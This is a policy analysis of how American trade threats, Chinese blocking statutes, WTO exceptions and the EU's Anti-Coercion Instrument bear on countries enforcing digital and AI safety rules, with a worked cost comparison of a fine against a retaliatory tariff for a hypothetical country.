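American threats seem to have delayed European enforcement more than they have stopped it. According to The Hill, the Commission held back a fine on Google in September 2025 because its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on cars. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine days later and fined X that December. Threats may have more influence on rules that are still in draft. In Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025), European officials said that they were only applying existing law, and pointed out that they had begun to delay or ease some upcoming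 rules.

### Promises in trade deals

A trade deal can limit future digital rules without mentioning a particular law. The 2025 agreement between the United States and the EU commits both "to address unjustified digital trade barriers" (German Marshall Fund, *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*). Greer says the deal includes a promise not to discriminate against American digital companies (Bloomberg, *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025). Šefčovič maintains that the EU will talk but cannot give up anything in its legislation, Kroet reported in April 2026. Both can claim to be keeping the deal because its commitment covers "unjustified" barriers, and they can disagree about which barriers those are.

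South Korea promised in its own deal not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. The pressure on South Korea continued. The Korea Times (2026) reported in April that Greer had possible Section 301 actions "in draft" and wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU.

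Malaysia promised in October 2025 not to impose a digital services tax on American companies. Less than three months later it blocked Grok for producing sexual images of women and children. Malaysia could defend that block more easily than a tax, since it was short, addressed an obvious harm and would have been equally justified against a Malaysian chatbot. A country negotiating a similar promise should ask for an exception that explicitly covers online safety and AI testing.

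### Threats over AI

Some of the threats already involve AI companies. In December 2025, USTR warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on European service companies, and it named the French AI developer Mistral among them, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that the warning extended to other countries that copy the EU's approach. Trump had earlier threatened to restrict chip sales to countries with "discriminatory" digital rules, according to The Hill. For a government that wants to run its own models, losing access to chips could be worse than a tariff.

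The retaliation threat most relevant to AI safety rules came in January 2026, when Britain was considering action against X over sexual images generated by Grok. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, said she would propose sanctions on Britain if it blocked X. Her proposal was not US government policy, and Britain did not block X.

None of these threats mentioned the AI Act's duty to test models for dangerous abilities. The Commission has not yet fined anyone for breaching it, so American officials have had less to object to. The White House would also find it awkward to call safety tests unreasonable after asking American developers to commit to audits. But ChatGPT now falls under the Digital Services Act, which American officials already attack as censorship. A fine on OpenAI over how ChatGPT answers questions about an election would probably bring the same response as a fine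 on X.

### China's countermeasures

Chinese law may also forbid a Chinese provider to cooperate with a foreign regulator. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, companies need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. If the EU's AI Office demanded safety records from a company in Hangzhou, the company might have to ask Beijing for permission, and Beijing could refuse or take months to answer. If the company handed over the records anyway, it would risk a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of its business licence.

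European judges have not accepted a company's home-country law as an excuse for withholding information. In 2024 the European Commission demanded emails from the European offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Some of the emails were stored in China, and Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented it from complying. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

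In January 2025, after a six-month investigation similar to a Section 301 case, China's commerce ministry concluded that the way the EU investigated subsidies to Chinese companies was a barrier to trade. Rules from 2021 also let the ministry forbid people in China to comply with a foreign law if it considers the law's reach outside the country that passed it unjustified. If a company obeys the law despite such an order, anyone harmed as a result can sue it in China. The ministry wrote those rules mainly with American sanctions in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply them to an AI safety order.

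These laws can make it impossible for a company to obey both countries, a conflict that the US Supreme Court did not find in the case of the London reinsurers. A regulator can avoid some of this conflict by asking for evidence that the company can provide without exporting it from China. The regulator's own experts can test a model through the company's API or on published weights.

### When the supplier cuts users off

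A country can threaten to deny a foreign provider access to its users, but those users also depend on the provider, and the provider's home government can cut them off first. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the order as part of a wider American practice of deciding which models companies may release. The order showed that the US government can take a commercial model off the market, although it was not retaliation for a foreign rule.

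A home government's power to make a provider cut off service to another country hurts small countries most. If 400,000 residents bring a provider €4.8 million a year, cutting them off for nineteen days would cost the company about €250,000. But a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes might have to go back to doing it by hand the same afternoon.

Using this power often would hurt the United States, because foreign customers would look for suppliers that Washington cannot control. Many already exist, including Chinese developers of open-weight models, and no government can recall a copy that a hospital has downloaded. The availability of these models weakens a country's own blocks, but it also protects the country against a supplier's government. A ministry can prepare by keeping a tested open-weight model ready and writing its software so that it can switch models quickly.

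### Whether the rules discriminate

American officials say that Europe sets its thresholds to cover American companies and spare its own. In Brussels in November 2025, they complained that thresholds often affect "almost exclusively US companies" (Eunews, 2025). *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026), published by ITIF, calls the Digital Markets Act "discriminatory" and "extractive", but favors a negotiated solution, with Section 301 as a last resort. In July 2026 a group of US lawmakers made a similar charge against the Digital Services Act, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

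The cost of the two Acts to American companies is uncertain. Steptoe gives an illustrative figure of up to $50 billion a year, which assumes that the companies spend 2 per cent of their worldwide revenue on compliance.

The Commission denies that its rules discriminate against American companies, and Ireland's ambassador in Washington has said, "We do not discriminate." The Digital Markets Act covers seven companies, five of them American. *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (Küsters, 2026) lists the other two as Booking, which is based in the Netherlands, and ByteDance, which is Chinese. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties have applied to Zalando and Temu as well as to Meta. In 2025 the Irish privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million for its handling of Europeans' data.

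The nationalities of the companies a rule covers cannot settle whether it discriminates against Americans. If American companies run most of the largest services, a fair rule about large services will mostly cover American companies. But a legislature could also choose a size threshold because it excludes a local champion. France's digital tax gave the United States some support for a claim of discrimination, because French ministers called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and only one of the roughly 30 companies it was expected to cover was French.

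A user threshold looks less protectionist if the companies just below it pose much less danger than those above it. Suppose a country of ten million people sets its threshold at 10 per cent of the population, or one million users. Four American chatbots are above the threshold, and the largest local one has 900,000 users. The Americans will suspect that the government chose the number to protect the local company, even if it copied the percentage from the EU. The government could respond by applying the main child-safety duties from 500,000 users, which would cover the local chatbot too, because a teenager faces the same risk from it as from an American one. The AI Act's threshold for training computation is easier to defend against a charge of protectionism because it doesn't depend on where a company is based or who its customers are.

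### A fine against a tariff

The American threat changes the earlier calculation for country A, the hypothetical country whose market is worth €2 billion a year to a provider. Country A can fine the provider €600 million and has an 80 per cent chance of collecting, so the expected fine is €480 million. Suppose country A also exports €20 billion of goods a year to the provider's home country, which threatens a 10 per cent tariff on them.

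Importers in the provider's home country would pay the tariff at the border, but the exporters would lose money too. If their sales fell by a tenth, from €20 billion to €18 billion, they would lose €300 million in profit, assuming a 15 per cent margin. If they also cut prices by 2 per cent to keep their remaining customers, that would cost them another €360 million. Their total loss would be €660 million a year, more than the fine would bring in.

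If the tariff lasted three years, the loss would be €1.98 billion. A government that weighed only this loss against the fine would drop the fine if it thought the tariff was more than 24 per cent likely. If country A gave up both the fine and the block, the provider would benefit even if the tariff never took effect, because defying the rule would be worth €2 billion a year to it and complying only €1.85 billion.

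The comparison leaves out the benefit of safer chatbots, which is the reason for the rule. If that benefit were worth €700 million a year to the country's residents, the rule would be worth keeping even with the tariff in force. The government could still face pressure to drop it, because a few hundred exporters would know exactly what they were losing and could lobby the trade minister, while the benefit would be spread among millions of parents and patients who would hardly notice it.

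A government can reduce the risk of retaliation by choosing its penalties carefully. Large fines based on worldwide turnover attract the most attention, and ITIF's *The EU’s Latest Google Fine Confirms the DMA Was Built to Target* (2026) calls on Washington to demand an end to them. A fine based on local turnover would provoke less anger but would also deter the provider less. The case against Brazil suggests that orders and blocks can bring retaliation too.

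### What trade law offers

GATS, the WTO's agreement on services, has exceptions for measures needed to protect public morals, public order, health or safety. The best-known case began in 2003, when Antigua and Barbuda complained that American law kept its gambling websites out. The WTO's judges accepted in 2005 that the United States could ban online betting to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. By the same reasoning, an AI safety rule should qualify for an exception if it covers local and foreign providers alike, but might not if it exempts a local chatbot.

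Antigua largely won its case, but the WTO authorised it to retaliate by only up to $21 million a year, a trivial amount to the United States, which kept its ban. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeal court has also been unable to hear cases, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. When a panel ruled in 2020 that Section 301 tariffs on China broke WTO rules, the United States appealed to that court, and the ruling has had no effect. A legal exception therefore gives a government a good argument in negotiations but does not stop a tariff.

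### Answering together

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, was designed for this kind of pressure. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to interfere with a decision that belongs to the Union or a member state. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on foreign service companies, exclusion from public contracts or restrictions on intellectual property. It could therefore retaliate against American services such as software and banking, where the United States sells Europe more than it buys, instead of taxing goods such as bourbon.

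The procedure is slow. The Commission has about four months to examine a case. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion occurred, by a qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65 per cent of the population). After that, the EU must negotiate before taking any countermeasure. A government worried about its country's car exports may not want to risk them to protect French wine. The EU had never used the instrument before January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. Several governments wanted to prepare it then, but he withdrew the threat within days.

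Countries outside the EU would have to make their own arrangements. The 2021 settlement on digital taxes is mildly encouraging, since five governments negotiated together and kept their taxes, while Canada acted alone in 2025 and gave up its tax within two days. But the 2021 group was dealing with President Biden, who wanted a global tax agreement, and that may have mattered more than the number of countries. The forced-labour tariffs on more than 60 countries in July 2026 also suggest that the US government is willing to confront many countries at once, at least when they are not coordinating.

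Ten countries like country A could make three fairly modest promises to one another: to adopt the same safety rule, to keep it if the United States punishes one of them, and to share the cost. If the tariff fell only on country A, its exporters would lose €660 million a year, and each of the ten countries would contribute €66 million a year towards that loss. The United States could still offer one member a better deal for leaving the group, and the country that exports most to the United States would be the most tempted. Members would be more likely to stay if the rule addressed a harm that all ten governments were already accountable for addressing at home, such as sexual images of children.
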